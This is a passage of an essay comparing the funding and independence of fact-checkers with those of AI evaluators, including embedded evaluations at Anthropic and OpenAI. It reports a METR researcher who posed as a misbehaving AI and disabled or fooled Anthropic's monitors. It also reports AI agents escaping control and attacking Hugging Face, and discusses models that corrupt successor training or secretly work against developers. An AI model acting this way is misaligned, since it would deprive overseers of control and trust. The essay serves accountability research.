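Even so, these studies are very relevant to Zuckerberg's accusation. Meta's partners rated posts by ordinary users, not politicians' statements, and the researchers found the difference among ordinary users. So fair fact-checkers would probably have produced imbalanced ratings on Facebook too. That doesn't prove Meta's partners were fair, since bias could have made the imbalance larger.

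### What does the public think?

In early 2019, Pew asked Americans whether fact-checkers deal fairly with all sides. Half said yes, and 48% said fact-checkers tend to favor one side. Favoritism was seen by 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats (Walker and Gottfried 2019, *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor one side*).

Republicans distrusted news organizations even more than fact-checkers. In the same survey, 89% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats said that news organizations favor one side. So some of the hostility toward fact-checkers is probably hostility toward the media in general, which better fact-checking would not remove.

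That general distrust has lasted. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults, 45% of Republicans said that media reporting is rarely or never based on facts, compared with 18% of Democrats. Only 17% of all adults said they would be very likely to consider information factual because the media had verified it, compared with 39% for a nonpartisan source. Fact-checkers would like to be seen as nonpartisan, but many Republicans don't see them that way.

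Americans are less divided about some kinds of moderation than others. Roll Call's *Republicans dislike social media fact-checking, Democrats welcome it, survey says* (2020) reports that 73% of Democrats approved of social media companies labeling elected officials' posts as inaccurate or misleading, while 71% of Republicans disapproved. But Boston University's *Americans Expect Social Media Content Moderation* (2025) reports that 61% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats accept the removal of false information about public health. Removing a post is harsher than labeling it, but labeling may be more divisive because a label on a senator's post feels like an attack on the senator's party.

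In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), Cameron Martel and David Rand pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Participants saw true and false news posts. Some saw warning labels on many of the false posts, while others saw no labels. On average, the labels reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among people who strongly distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

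Distrust of fact-checkers made the labels less effective but not useless. Participants knew they were in a study, so they may have paid more attention to the labels than someone scrolling through Facebook would. Still, the experiments provide no evidence that labels from distrusted fact-checkers do more harm than good, at least for readers' beliefs about the labeled post. Meta could have kept the labels for their effect on readers, even if many of those readers disliked the fact-checkers.

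### Can Community Notes replace fact-checkers?

Zuckerberg's announcement came less than two weeks before Trump's second inauguration. When a reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to his past threats, Trump said, "Probably." Zuckerberg may also have believed that fact-checkers were biased. But if he mainly wanted a better relationship with the new president, the evidence about bias would have made little difference to his decision.

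Community Notes have some advantages. They can appear on politicians' posts, and a note needs support from people with different politics. The public also seems fairly open to them. In Boston University's *Across parties, Americans accept removal of false health info* (2025), 49% of respondents said it was acceptable for platforms to rely on user-written notes to verify posts about health, and 19% disagreed.

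The need for agreement also keeps most notes from appearing. In the data that Renault and colleagues used, users found only 9% of the proposed notes helpful enough to publish. Users proposed 1,011 notes on posts from Joe Biden's account, and only 13 passed. Many of the rejected notes were surely bad, but a correct note about a divisive subject can also fail because one side won't support it.

Meta's version started slowly. A *Washington Post* writer submitted 65 notes about conspiracy theories, deepfakes and hoaxes, and Meta published three. The *Post* concluded that the system was failing. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that the *Post* had presented an opinion as a finding. One person's notes are a small sample, and the writer chose which posts to correct, but the result is roughly in line with X's figures.

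Community Notes also depend on fact-checkers for some of their evidence. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), Nadav Borenstein and colleagues used language models to identify the sources that X's note-writers cite. They found that notes cite fact-checkers up to five times as often as earlier research had reported. Notes about posts connected to a wider false story, such as a conspiracy theory, were especially likely to cite them. An amateur would need days to find the evidence in these cases. If fact-checkers close because Meta has stopped paying them, note-writers will have fewer articles to cite.

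TikTok began introducing a similar notes system, Footnotes, in 2025 (Pew Research Center, *Most Americans say Republican and Democratic voters cannot agree on basic facts*), but it still pays fact-checking organizations.

### Lawsuits, harassment and visas

Fact-checkers around the world also face pressure from courts, governments and angry readers. In the IFCN's survey, 20.4% of organizations said they had faced legal action over their journalism in 2025, up from 16.4% the year before. These figures don't show how many of the lawsuits had merit. A weak lawsuit can still do a lot of damage, because most of these organizations have budgets under $500,000 and have to pay lawyers before the case is decided.

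The American television journalist John Stossel sued Facebook and a fact-checker in 2021 over labels on his videos about climate change. Facebook's lawyers argued that the labels were protected opinion, and a judge dismissed the case the following year. Conservative critics quoted the argument as an admission that fact-checks are just opinions. But in American libel law, "opinion" can include a conclusion drawn from facts the reader can see. This gives fact-checkers a legal as well as a journalistic reason to show their sources.

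Harassment is more common than legal action, though it may be declining. About 65% of organizations reported harassment or threats in 2025, down from 78% in 2024. Of those that gave details, four in five said people had targeted individual staff members, and 17% had changed how they worked, for example by altering bylines or pausing coverage. Donors and platforms are often accused of influencing what readers see, and harassment may have done so at the organizations that made changes.

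The US government has also begun treating fact-checking as a possible reason to keep people out of the country. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the State Department had told consular officers to check applicants for H-1B visas, which go to skilled workers, for past work in fact-checking, content moderation and related fields. Officers were to refuse anyone they found complicit in censoring protected speech in the United States. Later that month, the department barred five Europeans whom it accused of pushing American platforms to censor. None of the five ran a fact-checking organization; they included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and leaders of groups that track hate speech and disinformation.

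Critics who accuse fact-checkers of censorship blame them for something that Meta did. People can ignore a fact-checker's article, but Meta hid posts because of fact-checkers' ratings. Fact-checkers knew Meta would do this when they joined its program, so they share some of the responsibility. They also became easier to portray as censors because they sold their ratings to a company that enforced them.

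### Did anything reduce the accusation?

Fact-checkers and Facebook tried several ways to win over conservatives. In 2017, PolitiFact sent staff to Oklahoma, Alabama and West Virginia to meet readers, and checked claims by politicians there. It then hired two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, as "reader advocates." Gateway Journalism Review reports that PolitiFact fired the Democrat, Alan Grayson, within hours, after readers pointed out that he had been in a physical altercation with a reporter.

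Adding conservative partners may have persuaded some readers, but it did not protect Facebook's fact-checking program. Facebook started with *The Weekly Standard* in 2017, and The Daily Caller's Check Your Fact and The Dispatch joined later. Both later partners were in the program when Zuckerberg accused its fact-checkers of bias, and both lost Meta's money along with everyone else. Check Your Fact stopped updating in April 2025, according to Ryan.

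Better procedures didn't end the accusations of bias either. By the time of Pew's 2019 survey, the IFCN had required outside assessments for two years and had tightened its rules on neutrality, yet 70% of Republicans still thought fact-checkers favored one side. Without an earlier survey that asked the same question, we can't know whether these changes kept that number from being even higher. Transparency wasn't enough for PolitiFact, which had been publishing its sources since long before Meta dropped it. It ought to help, since 71% of the adults in AP-NORC's survey said that an explanation of how information was gathered is very or extremely important to them. But a list of sources shows how a fact-checker reached a verdict, and many critics are more upset about the claims that fact-checkers never checked.

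Greene and colleagues suggest that fact-checkers could address this complaint more directly by logging the claims that editors consider and by checking claims from a random sample of politicians. A random sample of claims would be better, because it would show whether one party is less accurate. Most of those claims would be too dull to interest many readers, but a large organization could spend perhaps a tenth of its time on them and publish the results separately.

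This would give fair-minded critics a good reason to change their minds, but a different method may not satisfy critics who mainly object to the results. Elon Musk, who owns X, had long praised its Community Notes. In February 2025, after notes contradicted claims about the popularity of Ukraine's president, he complained that governments and traditional media were gaming the system and promised to fix it. Volunteers had written those notes, and people who usually disagree had supported them, but Musk still suspected bias when he didn't like the content.

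## Who pays AI evaluators?

Disclosures by AI evaluators and their funders show that some evaluators rely on donors or governments, others on customers and investors, and a few on the companies they evaluate. Nobody surveys evaluators' income the way the IFCN surveys fact-checkers', so there is no estimate comparable to the one that Meta's fact-checking partners got about half of their revenue from Meta.

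Meta's money seems to have had little effect on fact-checkers' verdicts, more effect on what they chose to check, and a large effect on whether some of them survived. Any funder of AI evaluation could affect evaluators in the same three ways.

### Donations

METR gets almost all of its money from donations, plus a little from advising the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most capable models. The supporters it names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and some individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. Its first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

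Donations have grown quickly. METR estimated in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million altogether. In an August 2026 entry in its *Updates*, METR reported raising around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. That is nearly five times the estimate for 2026, but it probably won't last five years, because METR has since taken on more work, such as investigating AI incidents. Donors may also take several years to pay what they have committed.

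METR has become stricter about whose money it takes. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Barnes, once described a policy of accepting gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and METR got less than half of its funding this way. METR now bans such gifts, including those made at an employee's direction. The new rule is better, because many of these employees own shares that could lose value after an unfavorable evaluation. It also costs METR donations, since people who work on AI and worry about it are some of its most likely donors.

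The rule on METR's donation page doesn't mention investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought METR money. He also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Bak-Coleman (2026) complains in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the evaluators' shared standard, AEF-1, lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Tallinn has publicly called for AI development to slow down, so it seems unlikely that he donates to get Anthropic better reviews. But readers need to know about the investment to judge this for themselves.

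Donors probably influence what METR examines more than what it concludes. METR concentrates on whether companies could lose control of their AI, and it attracts donors who worry about that. A donor who cared more about biased hiring software would fund a different organization. If few such donors exist, evaluators will do little work on hiring software.

METR's *Why donate?* attributes the organization's independence to its wide range of donors. That is plausible, but METR's public list of supporters doesn't give amounts, and its confidentiality policy covers funding (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). If METR applied the IFCN's 5% disclosure threshold to the $71 million, it would identify everyone who had committed about $3.6 million or more.

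### What are free tokens worth?

AI companies also give METR free tokens. For a model that is already on sale, it is easy to calculate what they would have cost:

value = number of runs × tokens per run × price per token

In a made-up example, an evaluator gives a model 200 tasks and runs each one five times. If each run uses 10 million tokens at $3 per million, the tokens are worth $30 per run and $30,000 for the whole test. If the tasks were longer and used ten times as many tokens, the total would be $300,000. Providing the tokens costs the developer less than these amounts, since the price normally includes a profit.

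Free tokens for testing the developer's own model are a bit like the copy of a book that a publisher sends to a reviewer. The evaluator needs them to do its job but can't use them to pay its expenses. Tokens for an unreleased model have no price, so the evaluator could not buy them.

But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering. Barnes mentioned that several companies provided free access for research even when METR wasn't evaluating anything for them. If METR would otherwise pay for its programmers to use an AI coding assistant, free tokens save it money just as a donation would. It would be reasonable to count these tokens as funding and leave out those used to test the supplier's models. METR could report the two amounts separately for each company, at list prices.

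METR could also use some of its $71 million to pay for tokens for public models. Then a company that disliked one of its reports could no longer raise METR's costs by withdrawing free tokens. Other support in kind is harder to refuse. When six METR employees began working at Anthropic in October 2026, Anthropic gave them equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These are worth little compared with METR's budget, but they come with access that is worth much more.

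METR has criticized a company that gives it free tokens. In early 2026 one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors "with modest effort." It adds, in Anthropic's favor, that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. This is some evidence that free tokens don't influence METR's verdicts, although outsiders can't see any criticism METR chose to leave out.

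### Government budgets

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute. No AI company can cut that budget, so government funding is the safest kind for an evaluator whose findings might displease a developer.

Governments have their own interests, though. A government that hopes an AI company will build data centers in its country may not want its institute to embarrass that company. There is no public evidence that this has changed a British test result, but there is good evidence that the British government influences what its institute studies. In February 2025, it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's tests of other risks may be excellent, but a voter who cares about biased AI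 will learn little from them.

Government funding can also disappear after an election or a budget crisis. If Britain cut the institute's budget, that might also affect METR, which the institute helps fund.

### Selling software and rankings

Apollo Research sells Watcher, software for monitoring AI agents. Most buyers of monitoring software have no reason to care whether a particular OpenAI model passes a safety test, so this income should put little pressure on Apollo to be lenient.

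In November 2026 OpenAI took on Apollo for a four-month pilot. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's team of six will examine, among other things, whether OpenAI could detect a model secretly working against it. Apollo also sells monitoring software, Watcher, which could even make it too harsh, because more companies may want such software if Apollo concludes that AI agents are hard to monitor. Apollo could reduce this concern by mentioning Watcher in any report on a company's monitoring. Selling software also affects what Apollo examines, since a researcher improving Watcher for a customer isn't testing models for the public. There is no public breakdown of Apollo's income, so outsiders can't tell how well it would manage without OpenAI.

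Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models on ability, speed and price, sells subscriptions and private testing to businesses. It says that companies can't pay for a place in its public rankings. Its customers want to know which model to buy, so it would lose business if they stopped believing the rankings. But they may be less interested in whether a model would deceive its developer, and a company that depends on subscriptions will mostly measure what its subscribers want to know.

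Arena ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It raised $100 million from investors in 2025 and then began selling evaluations to companies, including developers whose models it ranks. Those developers are its most obvious customers and have the most to gain from a high ranking.

In April 2025, before Arena began selling evaluations, researchers found that it had let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI developer. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and chance moved each score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the best score would be about 20 points too high on average, even if every vote were sincere. Arena disputed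 some of the analysis. Fees can't explain the practice, because Arena was not yet charging them, but a company that now earns money from developers has more reason to let them test privately.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over money in AI evaluation concerns FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch AI published in November 2024. Epoch is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and has been funded mostly by grants. The test had hundreds of new problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%.

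The same day, Epoch added a note to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the support until around the time of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was paying for them. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them. In January 2025, after a contractor's post drew attention to the arrangement, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors about it.

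OpenAI had run the o3 test itself, so it hadn't paid Epoch for a verdict. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. OpenAI had used an earlier version of the model and more computing power, and Epoch's set of problems had since changed, so the score doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated. But OpenAI's access to the solutions gave people a reason to doubt a result that might have been honest, and the secrecy increased their doubts.

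OpenAI's funding determined what could be tested. Epoch might not have been able to pay for hundreds of original problems without it, and the finished benchmark was useful to everyone who wanted to measure mathematical ability. Meta's funding benefited fact-checking in a similar way.

Afterwards, Epoch explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and set aside about 50 whose solutions OpenAI could not see. A model that had learned the answers to the other problems during training should do noticeably worse on the ones set aside. Epoch also promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly.

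The IFCN's funding rule would not have prevented this problem. It covers funding from the previous financial year, so a fact-checker in Epoch's position could have followed it and still waited until after the o3 announcement to disclose OpenAI's role. A better rule for AI evaluators would require them to name the sponsor whenever they publish a test or a result.

### Fees from the company under evaluation

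In 2024 Anthropic invited outsiders to propose new tests and offered to fund the good ones. According to The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding to build valuation tools for AI model safety*, Anthropic might then expand a project or buy the finished product. Its 2026 agreement with the consulting firm Accenture is far larger.

Accenture's AI unit, Faculty, will supply embedded evaluators, who work inside Anthropic and test its models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it said in its announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government. Anthropic says it will pay directly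 because neither kind of funding exists yet.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out criteria for the evaluators it uses. They should not own equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is easily independent by one measure, the share of its revenue that comes from Anthropic. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture as fees, the fees would be $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Meta's departure would have had little effect on a fact-checker that got 0.3% of its revenue from Meta.

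That calculation leaves out Accenture's other ties to Anthropic. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a report that Claude was unsafe could embarrass its consultants. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was in a similar position. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for the company. The staff at Faculty may also feel more pressure than Accenture as a whole, because their jobs could depend on this one customer.

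A pooled fund would weaken these incentives. Suppose Anthropic and three other AI companies each paid a quarter of the money and an independent board chose the evaluators. Anthropic could no longer dismiss an evaluator it disliked, and if it left the fund, the evaluators would lose a quarter of their funding instead of all of it. The fund would offer less protection if all the companies lost interest at once, which could happen if governments stopped asking for evaluations.

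### Goodfire, Anthropic and OpenAI

In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. In November 2026, OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, named Goodfire as one of its four embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman uses this case to criticize the AEF-1 standard. If Anthropic still holds its stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it. But the standard only forbids control by the company under evaluation, so a competitor could control the evaluator without breaking that rule. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

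Anthropic might benefit if Goodfire found serious problems at OpenAI, but Goodfire also has reasons to please OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire might get another offer, and its investors could make a great deal of money from a sale. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's leaders care about more than the price, but a sale to OpenAI would end Goodfire's independence from it.

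According to Bak-Coleman, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let experts with ties to a company that makes a competing drug join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. A similar rule could apply to conflicts like Anthropic's stake in Goodfire. Goodfire could do its technical work while another evaluator writes the public conclusions.

So far, though, few conclusions may be meant for the public. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to monitor and debug training, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Such work may be very good for safety, since a bug that OpenAI fixes can no longer cause harm. But the public learns little from private advice, just as it learned little from the unpublished fact-checks that TikTok bought.

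### Who would survive the loss of one AI company?

The answers below are estimates, and the last column lists some of the figures that would improve them.

| Evaluator | Main known support | If one AI company left | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Would survive | Size of each gift; value of free tokens |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government budget | Would survive | Value of support in kind from developers |
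| Accenture | Fees from thousands of clients | Firm would survive; its evaluation team might shrink | Anthropic's fees for evaluation |
| Goodfire | Investors and customers | Would probably survive for some time | OpenAI's payments; Anthropic's current stake |
| Epoch AI | Grants and commissioned work | Would probably survive; might lose a project | Fees for individual benchmarks |
| Artificial Analysis | Subscriptions and private testing | Would probably survive | Share of income from AI developers |
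| Arena | Investors and customers | Depends on its largest customers | Share of income from each developer |
| Apollo Research | Software sales and other income | Unclear | Nearly all of its income by source |

Most of these organizations are in a better position than the fact-checkers that got more than three-quarters of their revenue from Meta. But an evaluator can stay solvent and still become unable to do important work. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If Google withdrew, METR could still pay all its employees, but its next report would cover only three companies.

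Losing donors would threaten METR's finances more than losing an AI company would. Without amounts, we can't tell which donor matters most, but the large foundations and pooled funds are the obvious candidates, since few individuals could replace them. Having many donors offers limited protection if they tend to start and stop giving for the same reasons. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, a fund that had promised large sums to AI safety groups collapsed with it, and many of those groups lost money at the same time. METR could prepare for this by keeping enough of its $71 million in reserve to cover a year or two of spending, and by publishing how much of its income comes from its three largest donors.

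## Who decides what AI evaluators may see and publish?

An AI evaluator can refuse a company's money, but it still needs the company's permission to study a model that the public cannot use. The company usually also decides which records the evaluator may see, which employees it may talk to, and what it must leave out of its report. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their companies, on quite different terms.

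### What a test of a finished model misses

Evaluators used to get most models shortly before their release. On September 1, METR (2026) published a summary of one such test, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. METR had ten business days to use the model and read its reasoning. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on general trends in AI and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

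An evaluator who has only the finished model can test how it behaves, but can't examine how the company uses or safeguards it. Apollo Research points out that a company often uses a model internally long before releasing it. During that time, a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could do serious damage, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's safeguards, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs and how staff respond to an alarm.

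Access to information about training matters too, because developers can accidentally reward bad behavior. An evaluator with access to earlier versions of a model can see when a problem appeared and whether the developer fixed it or taught the model to hide it. The finished model might behave the same in either case.

### From outside tests to embedded evaluators

Companies began to offer evaluators more access after incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, especially an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September 2026, Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access." Both companies also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

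On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face, among others. It said it wants the public to be able to hold it accountable, but that some of the relevant information could help criminals or competitors. Embedded evaluators can see that information and tell the public what they conclude from it.

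Readers have to trust such a report much more than they have to trust a fact-check, because they can often repeat a fact-checker's work themselves. So it matters a great deal whether the evaluator is free to report what it found.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had by then already begun its most extensive study of Anthropic, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If each generation of AI helps build a better one, progress could outpace safety work.

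Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked on the study at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

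METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared how quickly the index rose in two periods:

speed-up = growth per year since October 2025 ÷ growth per year before

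METR estimated that the index now rises 1.9 times as fast as it used to, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. Overall, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

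METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. On the simplest reading, if the pace of progress has doubled, AI accounts for 80% of the increase, and without it Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR called this guess substantially uncertain but was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

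Access to unreleased models made some difference to the main estimate, but a small one compared with the uncertainty. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that an earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's documents was about 1.7 and rose to 1.9 when recent internal models were added. METR's access was probably more valuable for the evidence that did not depend on benchmarks, but the public has seen little of that evidence.

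### What did Anthropic redact?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information from the report. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence.

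METR included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted evidence included estimates of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms were improving and details of what might slow the company down. This information would be useful to a competitor, so Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but it is also what a skeptical reader would most want to see. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the public can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

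Redactions could skew the evidence readers see, even if every sentence in the published report is true. Suppose an evaluator has ten pieces of evidence, six of which suggest a dangerous acceleration. If the company removes four of those six as confidential, readers see two worrying pieces and four reassuring ones. METR's right to describe the effect of redactions gives readers some protection against this. But an evaluator can't always explain what is missing without revealing it, and METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe for this reason.

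Counting redactions is a poor way to judge how independent an evaluator is. Three documents that METR published about Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 show why:

| Document | What Anthropic could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of Mythos 5.1 test, September 1 | Review and edit the text | METR approved the final text |
| Review of misalignment risks, October 20 | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions |
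| Assessment of acceleration, November 5 | Redact non-public information | Redacted most of the best evidence |

Anthropic had more power over the October review than over the November assessment, but it redacted nothing in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say they based that review entirely on the company's internal Risk Report. After feedback from Anthropic, they made minor changes, including improvements to their method, but kept all their conclusions. METR had seen much more confidential information for the November assessment, so there was more to redact. An evaluator with deep access may therefore tell the public more, even in a heavily redacted report, than one with shallow access.

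One remedy is to let someone else read the full version. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Less drastically, a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality rules could read the redacted evidence and publish a short statement on whether it supports METR's conclusions. Competitors would learn nothing from the statement, and readers would no longer have to rely on METR alone.

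### METR and Anthropic disagree about a threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration of its research. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, the company described a significant speed-up that was still below a factor of two. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

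METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that they appeared to have crossed it. METR also calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

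Anthropic either could not use its redaction right to hide this disagreement or chose not to. An outsider could not have learned from the public report alone that Anthropic was less certain in private.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On November 16, OpenAI announced the first phase of its own program. It had chosen Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behavior of AI models.

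| Evaluator | What it will examine | Notable limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish some of what employees say |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
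| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch behavior such as deception and manipulation | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |

Reinforcement learning is a kind of training in which a model tries things and the developer's software rewards the desired results. OpenAI and METR reached a preliminary agreement on a second assessment of how well OpenAI monitors its AI agents.

Apollo's assignment is a little like fact-checking. According to Mowshowitz, it will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to undermine their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans two public reports, which will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

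Under its agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. This rule is useful but may be hard to enforce, because the most embarrassing evidence about a company's safeguards is often confidential as well, and an evaluator would struggle to prove why the company asked for a redaction. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

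Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and from employees who are mistaken. But some of the most useful things employees know, such as that a team ignored a warning because it was in a hurry, may not be written down anywhere, and OpenAI could keep the details out of the report by refusing to confirm them.

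Transluce has published its terms in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December 2026. They will be able to read models' raw reasoning and many records from earlier training and tests. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

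Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a good idea that other evaluators could easily copy. If OpenAI granted 18 of 20 requests, a reader who saw only the findings couldn't tell whether the two refusals concerned trivial files or the most important test results. A list of requests would often make that clear, much as a log of rejected claims would help readers judge a fact-checker.

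The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. One of the main reasons to embed evaluators is that dangerous behavior may appear before release. Transluce will be able to study at least one internal-only model, but the public will learn nothing directly from that work. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. That is better than leaving the final decision with the managers whose work Transluce is assessing, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so it can't fully replace an outside reader.

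OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Such a conflict arose in METR's work at Anthropic, where one member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. A cooling-off period would go further by removing the prospect of an immediate job, but it might discourage people from becoming evaluators. Few people understand how frontier models are trained, and most employers who want to hire those people are AI companies.

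### Is this employee-like access?

Many safety researchers think OpenAI's program falls far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow assignments and that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read employees' messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

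Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Evaluators can request a document only if they know or suspect it exists. An employee can mention a test that went badly or a team that the evaluators hadn't thought to ask about.

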